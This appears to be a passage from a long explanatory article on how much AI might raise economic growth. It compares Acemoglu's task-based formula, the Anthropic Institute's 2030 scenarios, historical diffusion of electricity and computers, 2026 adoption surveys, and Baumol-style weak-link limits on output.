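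Usage data can also raise the estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that applying the same framework to Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on how people use Claude, gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Estimates from Claude conversations suggest that people complete tasks about five times as fast with AI. Korinek and colleagues, who also work with Anthropic's data, start well below that figure because field trials and leading firms show smaller gains. People may bring an AI system the tasks it does best, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spend checking the answer afterwards.

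American budget forecasters remain near the bottom of the range. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected that AI would raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

### What the formula leaves out

The inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023. The writing experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the programming experiment used a tool based on GPT-3. The exposure ratings also cover software that people might build on language models, but not a system that can do nearly all cognitive work. Acemoglu's 0.66% therefore depends on the unstated assumption that AI over the decade will be a cheaper and more widespread version of what already exists.

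The formula also covers only some of the ways AI could raise output. Acemoglu lists four: automating tasks, helping people do them, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate includes the first two. He leaves out the third because AI mostly affects work that earlier machines didn't do, and the fourth partly because nobody knows what the new tasks will be. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks which applications "are really going to change how we do things". He also leaves out AI that speeds up science, because he thinks large effects from it are unlikely within ten years.

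A formula based on cost savings has a serious omission, because it covers only things people already do and leaves out new products. Economists could have used it to estimate how much early computers would save on payroll calculations, but not the value of video games or web search. However, some new AI products could raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu gives deepfakes and manipulative advertising as examples.

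A ten-year estimate that assumes a fixed saving per task also misses much of the gain that comes after a machine takes over the task. Jones and Tonetti argue that when automation is gradual, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year across sectors, they find. At that rate, the task would cost about 26% less after ten years and 45% less after twenty.

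Other omissions make the estimate too high. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit, and Acemoglu cites a study in which this slow phase lasts at least twenty years for digital technologies. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, which led him to doubt that smaller firms would adopt it quickly. That evidence is now out of date, since 18% of firms were using AI in late 2025, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use. But a firm that has started using AI hasn't necessarily reorganised, so his point about the need to reorganise still holds.

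### Running the formula with AGI

One can put much larger numbers into the formula. Suppose AI can do all the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. Suppose that using it always pays and that it cuts labour costs by 90%. With Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs:

0.624 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.535 ≈ 0.30

TFP would rise by 30% in ten years, about 45 times Acemoglu's estimate, but that is only about 2.7% a year. If we add investment in the same proportion as Acemoglu does, AI would add a little over 4 percentage points a year to GDP growth, for total growth of about 6%. That is three times the official baseline but well below Amodei's 10–15%.

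The answer isn't reliable, however, because the formula weights each task by its share of spending before AI. When a task becomes 90% cheaper, that share changes, and the size of the gain depends on how easily tasks can replace one another (the elasticity of substitution). If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, a 30% cut in costs lets the same inputs produce 1/0.70 times as much, a gain of 43%. If each task instead keeps a constant share of spending, so that people buy ten times as much of something that costs a tenth as much, the gain is 116%. The approximation breaks down gradually as the inputs grow:

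| Inputs | Formula as written | Fixed proportions | Constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.78% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| AGI in all cognitive jobs | 30% | 43% | 116% |

The choice hardly matters with Acemoglu's inputs. With Aghion and Bunel's, it changes the result by about a third, which is less than the effect of their disagreement with Acemoglu over any one of the three main inputs. With AGI, it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

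If machines could do every job, Acemoglu's model might give no finite figure for output. Machines in the model are made from the economy's output, so if they do enough of the work cheaply enough, output can be used to make machines that produce more output, without limit. Acemoglu adds a condition that rules this out, which is harmless for a study of chatbots but excludes by assumption the case that forecasters of explosive growth have in mind.

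Acemoglu defends the narrow scope in Project Syndicate. He concedes that nobody can say with confidence what AI will do in twenty or thirty years, but argues that most effects within ten years must come from existing technology and improvements to it. The formula also requires anyone who expects a large gain to say whether AI will reach more tasks, be profitable to use on more of them, or save more on each. Others can check that claim against evidence.

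This defends the method well but the inputs less well. If Hassabis and Amodei are right about when AGI will arrive, the 20% exposure and the 27% saving would no longer explain a gain this small, and only slow adoption could. Acemoglu's estimate is evidence of what the AI of 2023 was worth, but weak evidence of how much growth AGI would bring.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The September 2026 model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute keeps Hulten's theorem as a first approximation but solves the full equations, so that it can handle larger changes. It also lets AI's abilities and use grow over time. Five inputs describe AI:

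- **Tasks affected:** the share of the economy's work, weighted by wages, that AI can help with or take over.
- **Diffusion:** how often people actually use AI for that work. If AI can review contracts but firms use it for four in ten of them, diffusion is 40%.
- **Gain per task:** how much cheaper AI makes each task it is used for.
- **Share automated:** how much of AI's use replaces a worker instead of helping one.
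- **New tasks:** how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated.

At the mid-2026 starting point, AI affects 14% of tasks, according to data on how people use Claude at work, and diffusion is 10%, an assumption based on Census Bureau surveys. AI therefore does or assists with about 1.4% of the economy's work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
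|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Work done with AI (tasks affected × diffusion)* | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| *TFP, compared with no AI* | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| *Capital stock, compared with no AI* | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
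| *GDP, compared with no AI* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, with 4% of work affected against his 4.6% and a similar saving on labour, but it reaches his ten-year TFP gain by 2030. The MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains into annual rates of 0.12 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The substantial scenario therefore falls within the OECD's range, and the extreme one is about three times Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

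Even the extreme scenario isn't an upper limit on growth, because it doesn't describe AGI in full use. In it, AI does about half of today's cognitive work, and 70% of all work is done without AI. The scenario also includes no rapid progress in robotics and only a small effect of AI on innovation.

GDP rises much more than TFP in all three scenarios because AI also increases investment. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker now pays for computing and other capital, which encourages people to build more of it. In the substantial scenario, higher TFP accounts for roughly 3 points of the 8.3% GDP gain and extra capital for about 5. The result depends on how readily investors supply that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from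 32% to 21%, and if supply is unlimited at the old price, the gain rises to 43%.

### Which input matters most

The paper includes a simplified solution in which everyone who loses a job immediately finds another and AI has no effect on innovation. It gives a GDP gain of 8.9% for the substantial scenario, close to the published 8.3%, so it is accurate enough for comparing the inputs. The table below shows the effect of raising each input to its extreme value, one at a time.

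| Input changed | From | To | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +8.9% |
| Tasks affected | 30% | 50% | +15.5% |
| Diffusion | 40% | 60% | +13.8% |
| Cost saving per task | 36% | 55% | +11.1% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.25 | 0 | +10.9% |
| Share automated | 75% | 90% | +9.8% |
| All five | – | – | +43% |

The share of tasks affected changes GDP most, but only because its extreme value is further from the starting point. The model always multiplies this share by diffusion, so a 50% increase in either raises the GDP gain to 13.8%. The amount of work AI does matters more in this model than how much better it does the work, because a 50% increase in the gain per task, as the model measures it, raises the GDP gain only to 10.4%.

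Changing all five inputs at once adds far more than the sum of the separate changes, because their effects multiply. The resulting gain is larger than the published 32% because the full model also accounts for the time displaced workers take to find new jobs. Unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches almost 12%, and lost work and slow job changes reduce GDP by about 11 points.

In this model, GDP is higher when AI creates no new tasks for people, which is the opposite of what economists usually expect. This result reflects the model's assumptions more than it reflects AI, because new tasks in the model only return work from capital to labour and add nothing that people couldn't buy before. The model therefore leaves out the value of new products, as Acemoglu's formula does, even though it has an input for new tasks.

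The other result is that even automation with very small cost savings can raise GDP, while lowering wages. If the cost saving in the substantial scenario were under 10% instead of 36%, the TFP gain would shrink to about 0.7%. GDP would still be about 6% higher in the simplified solution, because automation would draw in so much capital, while the average wage would be about 2% lower than without AI. Acemoglu warns about this kind of growth. When GDP rises only because the economy has more capital, people have consumed less to build it, so they are not better off by the full increase in GDP. The TFP row of the scenario table is therefore a better guide than GDP to how much AI improves living standards.

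To reach the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI would have to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, about a twentyfold increase. Better models could account for part of the increase by raising the share of tasks affected from 14% to 50%. The rest requires diffusion to rise from 10% to 60%, and even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know how quickly firms would adopt AI.

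## How long capable AI takes to spread through the economy

The company leaders and the economists could both be right if the economy takes decades to absorb AGI. The large gains might then not come until the 2040s. Economists take this possibility seriously because electric motors and computers both worked well for decades before they did much for productivity. Much of that delay came from rebuilding factories and firms around them.

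### Electric motors and computers

A nineteenth-century factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts carried power from the shaft down to each machine, so machines had to be placed near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

When factories first adopted electric motors, most owners kept the existing layout. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes this "group drive" system, in which each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines so that materials moved straight through. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

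Factory owners waited to electrify because replacing plants that still worked didn't pay, and because electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

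Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that expensive labour and the new factories reinforced each other. The surge was also smaller outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2.0% a year, in the private economy as a whole, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

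Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see it "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up only after 1995. A firm that computerised its invoices but kept the same forms, departments and chain of approvals had changed its equipment without reorganising its work, much like a factory owner who attached a motor to the old shaft.

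### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and can make productivity look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that firms adopting a major new technology spend heavily on things such as new procedures, training and software fixes, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of goods a year. It takes ten people off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes and retrain everyone else. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have built something valuable, but the firm's accounts don't record it as an asset. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new processes help the firm produce $11 million worth of goods. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the improvement because the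 firm is now using an unrecorded asset that it paid for a year earlier. On a graph of measured productivity over time, the fall and the rise form a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate this hidden investment from stock prices. When investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, part of the difference probably reflects unrecorded assets. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, so a stock market bubble would be counted as hidden investment.

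The J-curve explains why a decade of weak productivity growth doesn't rule out large gains from AI later. But it gives no reason to expect those gains, because a technology that never produced them would look much the same at first.

### How long earlier technologies took

In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) estimated an average adoption lag of 44 years for 25 technologies over two centuries. The lag was 121 years for steam and motor ships, 48 for electricity and 16 for personal computers. For the seven technologies invented since 1950, it ranged from 7 years for the internet to 18 for liver transplants.

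These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, averaged over rich and poor countries. They don't measure how long a technology takes to reach most firms in one country. Measured by first use, generative AI spread almost at once, since people in much of the world could open ChatGPT in a browser within months of its launch. The 44-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long American firms will take to adopt AI.

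The measured lag also depends on the starting date. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies and found lags of 2 years for 4G mobile networks and 56 for solar power. But it dates 4G from its first commercial service, in Norway in 2009, and solar from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, so solar's 56 years include decades when it was too expensive for most uses. The lag for AGI will likewise depend on whether one counts from the first demonstration or from an affordable product.

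Within a country, economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share of adopters at time *t* = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b*t*))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts, *b* sets the speed, and *a* sets the starting point. Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again near the end. The curve works well for the number of adopters but less well for how much they use the technology. Comin and Mestieri report that the curve failed to fit 53% of cases when researchers measured intensity of use, such as electricity produced per person. Countries kept finding more uses for electricity long after they first had it.

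### How far AI had spread by autumn 2026

Estimates of AI adoption differ widely because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares an earlier Census figure with figures from Ramp and McKinsey. Ramp, which processes business payments, counts customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. McKinsey surveys people about their organisations, more than a third of which have over $1 billion in revenue. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* surveys American workers.

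| What counts as adoption | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, worldwide | nearly 90% | McKinsey, in Benaich |
| US firm paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Ramp, in Benaich |
| US firm used AI in the previous two weeks | 24.6% | Census, in Kent Applied |
| US worker uses generative AI for work | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Share of US work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | Harvard University |
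| Share of US work hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% | Harvard University |

The Census figure, the best guide to how many firms use AI at all, rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The rate was much higher among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, a count of firms understates how many people work where AI is in use. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

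If the Census figure followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, its rise over those eleven months would imply that half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by the spring of 2033. Two readings are far too few to determine the curve, and the true ceiling may be lower. The next readings may also be hard to compare with these, because an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI from October 19. Still, most firms will probably start using AI within a decade, even without AGI.

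AI use is much shallower than the adoption rates suggest. For most tasks, the majority of people who do them still work without AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links AI use to workers' occupations and tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but in fewer than 3% of tasks do at least half.

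The worker figures have also risen less steadily than the Census figure. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it was back at 40.5%. Millions of workers probably didn't stop using AI over the summer, so some of this change is survey noise. The share of work hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That share will reach 10% around 2040 if it keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year, or in 2031 if it keeps growing by a third each year. The data so far are consistent with both paths.

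### First use and reorganised work

The average worker still seems to use AI as an assistant rather than as an agent, a system that carries out whole tasks on its own. Most of these surveys don't separate the two, so this is an inference from the hours workers spend using AI and the hours they save. If agents were doing whole tasks, a few minutes of instructions and checking would save hours of work, and workers would save more time than they spent using AI. In August, they spent 5.3% of their hours using AI and saved 2.1%. The same work would have taken about 7.4% of their hours without AI, so they saved about 28%, close to the 27% that Acemoglu took from experiments with much older models.

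*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, while 9% say it saves them at least eight hours a week. That 9% accounts for more than half of all the hours saved.

Saved time also doesn't automatically become output. If workers had turned all of the 2.1% time saving into extra production, TFP would already be about 1.2% higher (2.1% × labour's 57% share of income), nearly twice the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years, although 69% of the firms used it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026)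 cites similar answers from American firms to the Census Bureau, with 95.7% reporting no effect on their number of employees and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases.

Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or they may spend the saved time on things that nobody measures. But the figures also fit the group-drive stage of electrification, when factories had electric motors but had not yet changed their layouts to take advantage of them.

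The executives expect more from the next three years, a productivity gain of 1.4%. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, near the bottom of the OECD's range for countries with high exposure to AI. Firms' short-term forecasts of their own AI use have recently been accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. But predicting productivity three years ahead is much harder, and the executives presumably weren't assuming that AGI would arrive by then.

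### Why AI might spread faster, and why it might not

Companies can adopt AI without putting up new buildings. A law firm can start using a better model on the laptops it already has, whereas a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to build a new plant. When the model improves, every customer can have the new version the same day.

The price of AI is also falling much faster than the price of electricity did. Checking AI's output may remain the main expense, as in contract review, but with cheaper models, companies can afford to run a task several times and compare the answers, or have one model check another's work.

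AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising. Much of the cost of adopting software comes from connecting it to old systems, cleaning up records, writing procedures and training staff. Unlike an electric motor, a capable agent could do a lot of this work. The hidden investment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe would then become cheaper as AI improved, and the J-curve would be shallower and shorter.

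The economy can also change without old firms changing, because new firms can build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Yotzov and colleagues found higher rates of AI use at younger firms. But a new bank or hospital needs licences, capital and people's trust, which are hard to get quickly.

Unreliability is one reason for delay. A system that gets 95% of its steps right and can't correct its errors will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. Another reason is that some of the knowledge a job requires is unwritten. An experienced lawyer knows which clients give way on payment terms, but may never have written it down. A firm can't give an AI agent this knowledge unless its employees share it, and employees who fear for their jobs have little reason to do so.

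Uncertainty about liability would slow the adoption of even a reliable system with all the relevant knowledge. Insurers, courts and regulators will take time to decide who is responsible when a machine misses a legal clause or a tumour on a scan. Organisations are also slow to change because departments protect their budgets, contracts run for years, and managers hesitate to dismantle a process that works.

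### Amodei, Patel, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy faster than earlier technologies did, but not overnight. In the February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described fast improvement in models, followed slightly later by fast adoption in the economy. To show the speed, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. His example of delay was Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Individual developers and start-ups adopted it months before large companies did, because large companies first had to put it through legal, security and purchasing reviews.

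He also runs his company as though he can't be sure when customers will pay for powerful AI, even if he is confident about when it will exist. He explained that Anthropic buys less computing than his expectations for AI might seem to justify, because the company could go bankrupt if the revenue came even a year late.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people often blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that the models can't yet do the work. Firms hire people all the time, even though new employees need months to learn the job and may turn out to be bad at it. An AI with a good employee's abilities would be easier to hire, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes, and once one copy had done the job well, the firm could be confident that the others would too. Patel argues that if AI had those abilities, firms would already be hiring it as widely as they hire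 people.

His comparison helps separate gaps in AI's capabilities from other obstacles to adoption. If a new hire would overcome an obstacle within a few months, an AI that can't overcome it lacks a capability. Unreliability is an obstacle of this kind, and so is the lack of much tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job. Liability, purchasing rules and office politics would slow the adoption of even a perfect machine. An AI that couldn't learn a job as people do would arguably not be AGI, so anyone who assumes AGI can't also cite unreliability or poor learning as a reason to expect slow diffusion.

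Patel's argument is weaker for gains that require reorganisation. A firm could put an AI into an existing job as easily as a factory owner could attach a motor to an existing shaft, but redesigning a hospital around AI means changing the jobs of thousands of people, many of whom can refuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly mainly because people, organisations and institutions can only change so fast, and a more capable model doesn't make them change faster. By "normal technology" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They also expect safety concerns to slow adoption where mistakes are serious, because developers can't learn how a system fails in a hospital without introducing it there gradually.

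Narayanan and Kapoor were right to distrust early comparisons with personal computers. Harvard's tracker shows that generative AI reached about the same share of workers in a third of the time, but a worker can try a chatbot for free, while an employer had to buy each computer. Their 2025 essay cited an estimate that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The latest figure is 5.3%, so use is deepening, but not nearly fast enough to refute their view that AI will spread slowly.

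### How much of the gap delay can explain

Tom Cunningham, who compiled many of the forecasts discussed earlier, offers a simple test of the claim that slow diffusion explains low forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives and adds half a percentage point a year to growth for twenty years:

1.005^20 ≈ 1.105

The economy ends up only about 10% larger than it would have been, which is a small gain from a machine that can do most cognitive work, even if it arrives gradually.

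The formula from the previous section shows how small. If investment rises in proportion to output, a 10% gain in GDP requires a TFP gain of about 5.7%. With AI cutting labour costs by 90% wherever firms use it, and labour making up 53.5% of costs, it would need to do about 12% of the economy's work:

0.057 ÷ (0.90 × 0.535) ≈ 0.12

After twenty years, then, AI would be doing less than a fifth of the work in cognitive jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. Even if diffusion were only half complete by then, the final gain on a symmetrical S-curve would be only a little over 20%. Tyler Cowen thinks that AGI arrived in 2025 and expects about half a point of extra growth a year. If he expects that rate to last for twenty years, he must think either that AGI will still have spread very little by 2045 or that it can do much less for output than its name suggests.

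Suppose instead that the final gain is large and only the speed of diffusion is uncertain. In the table below, AGI eventually makes the economy two or ten times as large as it would have been without AI, growing at 2% a year. Diffusion follows an S-curve from 1% to 99% over 10, 20 or 40 years, and each percentage point of diffusion raises output by the same percentage.

For example, if AI takes 40 years to spread through the economy and full adoption doubles output, adoption rises from 1% to 9.1% in the first decade. Output at the end of that decade is 2^0.081 ≈ 1.058 times what it would otherwise have been, so AI has added just under 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

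| Time to spread | Final gain 2×: growth in years 1–10 | Final gain 2×: growth in years 11–20 | Final gain 10×: growth in years 1–10 | Final gain 10×: growth in years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.2% | 2.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 years | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 40 years | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 12.1% |

If AI eventually doubles output, then depending on how quickly it spreads, growth in the first decade could be 9.2%, just below Amodei's range, or 2.6%, almost exactly the 2.5% that the median forecaster expects. Delay alone can therefore explain nearly the whole gap for that decade, but only if AI takes forty years to spread. That is about as long as American industry took to electrify, even though AI needs no new factories. If AI took twenty years, growth would be 5.5%, and delay would explain only a little over half of the gap. If AI eventually raised output tenfold,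 growth would be nearly twice the official baseline even with a forty-year delay.

Anyone who explains modest growth forecasts by slow diffusion must also expect growth to speed up later. With forty-year diffusion, a doubling brings growth of 4.9% in the second decade, and a tenfold gain brings 12.1%. Official forecasters don't expect this. Their baseline growth rates fall in the long run, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will add less than 4% to productivity even by 2075. They expect the total gain to be small, not just late. Either they don't have AGI in mind, or they think the work AI can't do will hold back output even after every firm has adopted AI.

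## How far tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth

If every firm started using AI as soon as it was good enough, some work would become almost free, but other work would stay as slow and expensive as before. A hospital with unlimited correct diagnoses would still need people to lift and wash patients, and a builder with free architectural drawings would still have to pay for bricks and bricklayers. Economists call these remaining tasks weak links. Company leaders and economists would still disagree about growth because they disagree about how many weak links there will be and how much they matter.

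### Where the money goes when some things become cheap

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the increase in use is too small to offset the lower price, so the cheaper task's share of spending falls.

Suppose an economy spends half its money on desk work and half on hands-on work, and desk work then becomes 99% cheaper relative to hands-on work. If σ is 2, desk work's share of spending rises to 99%. If σ is 1, its share stays at half. If σ is 0.5, its share falls to 9%, and if σ is 0.3, to 4%. In the last two cases, nearly all the money goes to hands-on work, so making desk work even cheaper would hardly help anyone.

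This drift of spending towards whatever stays expensive is called Baumol's effect. The economist William Baumol illustrated it in the 1960s with live music. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

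Computers show the same effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as its price collapsed.

A low σ means that one task is a poor replacement for another. In these models, a machine can still replace a person perfectly at a given task. For example, a self-driving lorry may drive as well as any trucker, but extra driving doesn't make up for having nobody to load the goods.

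### The ceiling on output

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, 50 at desks and 50 doing hands-on work, with no other inputs. AI then makes desk work free and unlimited. Output rises for two reasons: each hands-on worker has all the desk work they could want to go with their own, and the 50 desk workers can move to hands-on jobs. If *s* is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, the most that output can rise is:

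maximum output ÷ original output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If *s* and σ are both 0.5, output quadruples, because unlimited desk work doubles it and twice as many hands-on workers double it again. As σ nears 0, the economy needs the two kinds of work in almost fixed proportions, so unlimited desk work adds almost nothing by itself. Output then little more than doubles, even with twice as many hands-on workers.

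A fourfold rise over ten years is about 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range. Over thirty years, it is 4.7% a year, within the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Maximum output, σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| 50% | 2× | 2.7× | 4× |
| 75% | 4× | 7.2× | 16× |
| 95% | 20× | 72× | 400× |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

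The ceiling rises slowly at first and then very steeply as AI does more of the work. Two people who agree on σ can therefore expect very different economies if one thinks AI will do half of today's work and the other thinks it will do 95%. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help people with the tasks it can't do by itself. If AI made people 50% more productive at those tasks, every ceiling in the table would be 50% higher.

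*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 debate on this question between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu thought that AI could raise output ten to a hundred times even if it could never do 25% of tasks. By the formula, a rise that large requires σ to be between about 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.3, output would rise only sevenfold. Clancy replied that machines had been taking over tasks for more than a century, freeing people to do other work, without American growth speeding up. Besiroglu answered that each earlier machine took over one small part of production and forced firms to make expensive changes around it, whereas AI that can do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once.

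If machines can do everything, there are no leftover tasks for people to limit, and the ceiling disappears. Output can then go into machines that produce more output, the loop that Acemoglu's model rules out by assumption:

growth ≈ share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

But full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. If the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows only 3% a year. If better machines produce 80 cents, it grows 11%, and if machines keep improving, growth keeps accelerating.

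*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. The few remaining tasks can absorb so much of the spending that they hold back overall growth, which is known as Baumol's effect.

### What Jones and Tonetti found in past automation

Stanford economists Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti have tried to estimate how strongly weak links have held back growth so far. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each of several industries and in American private business as a whole. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

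Jones and Tonetti combined this with official figures for output, wages and capital. They calculated that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and in computer manufacturing at least 9.5 points faster. They also found that most growth depended on machines spreading to new tasks. If machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

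That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their measured lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main finding also changed between versions. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to the spread of automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributed around half of economic growth to automation.

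Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. One review of many studies found an average of about 0.3 for how easily firms substitute machines for labour, and newer studies found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures, because part of what the studies measure is firms handing whole tasks to machines. That is a reasonable argument for a low σ, but σ could still be well above 0.3, and the ceiling is sensitive to the difference.

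In their most striking example, AI does everything a remote worker with a computer could do, infinitely well. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP, and calculate that output would rise by only 18%. But the calculation holds the amount of other work fixed, so the displaced workers add nothing. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of about 48%, even with no new investment.

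Jones has since made a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that GDP rises by 19% in his calculation when AI replaces half of the economy's inputs. The formula for the case in which displaced workers don't move gives the same figure when σ is 0.2, so weak links hold back growth even more in this version of the example.

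### Two simulations with very different results

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research improves machines so that they can take over more tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers, one in which machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950 and one in which they improve at the pace of the computer industry.

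The newest results come from a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which calls the second case "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.04× | 3.2× |

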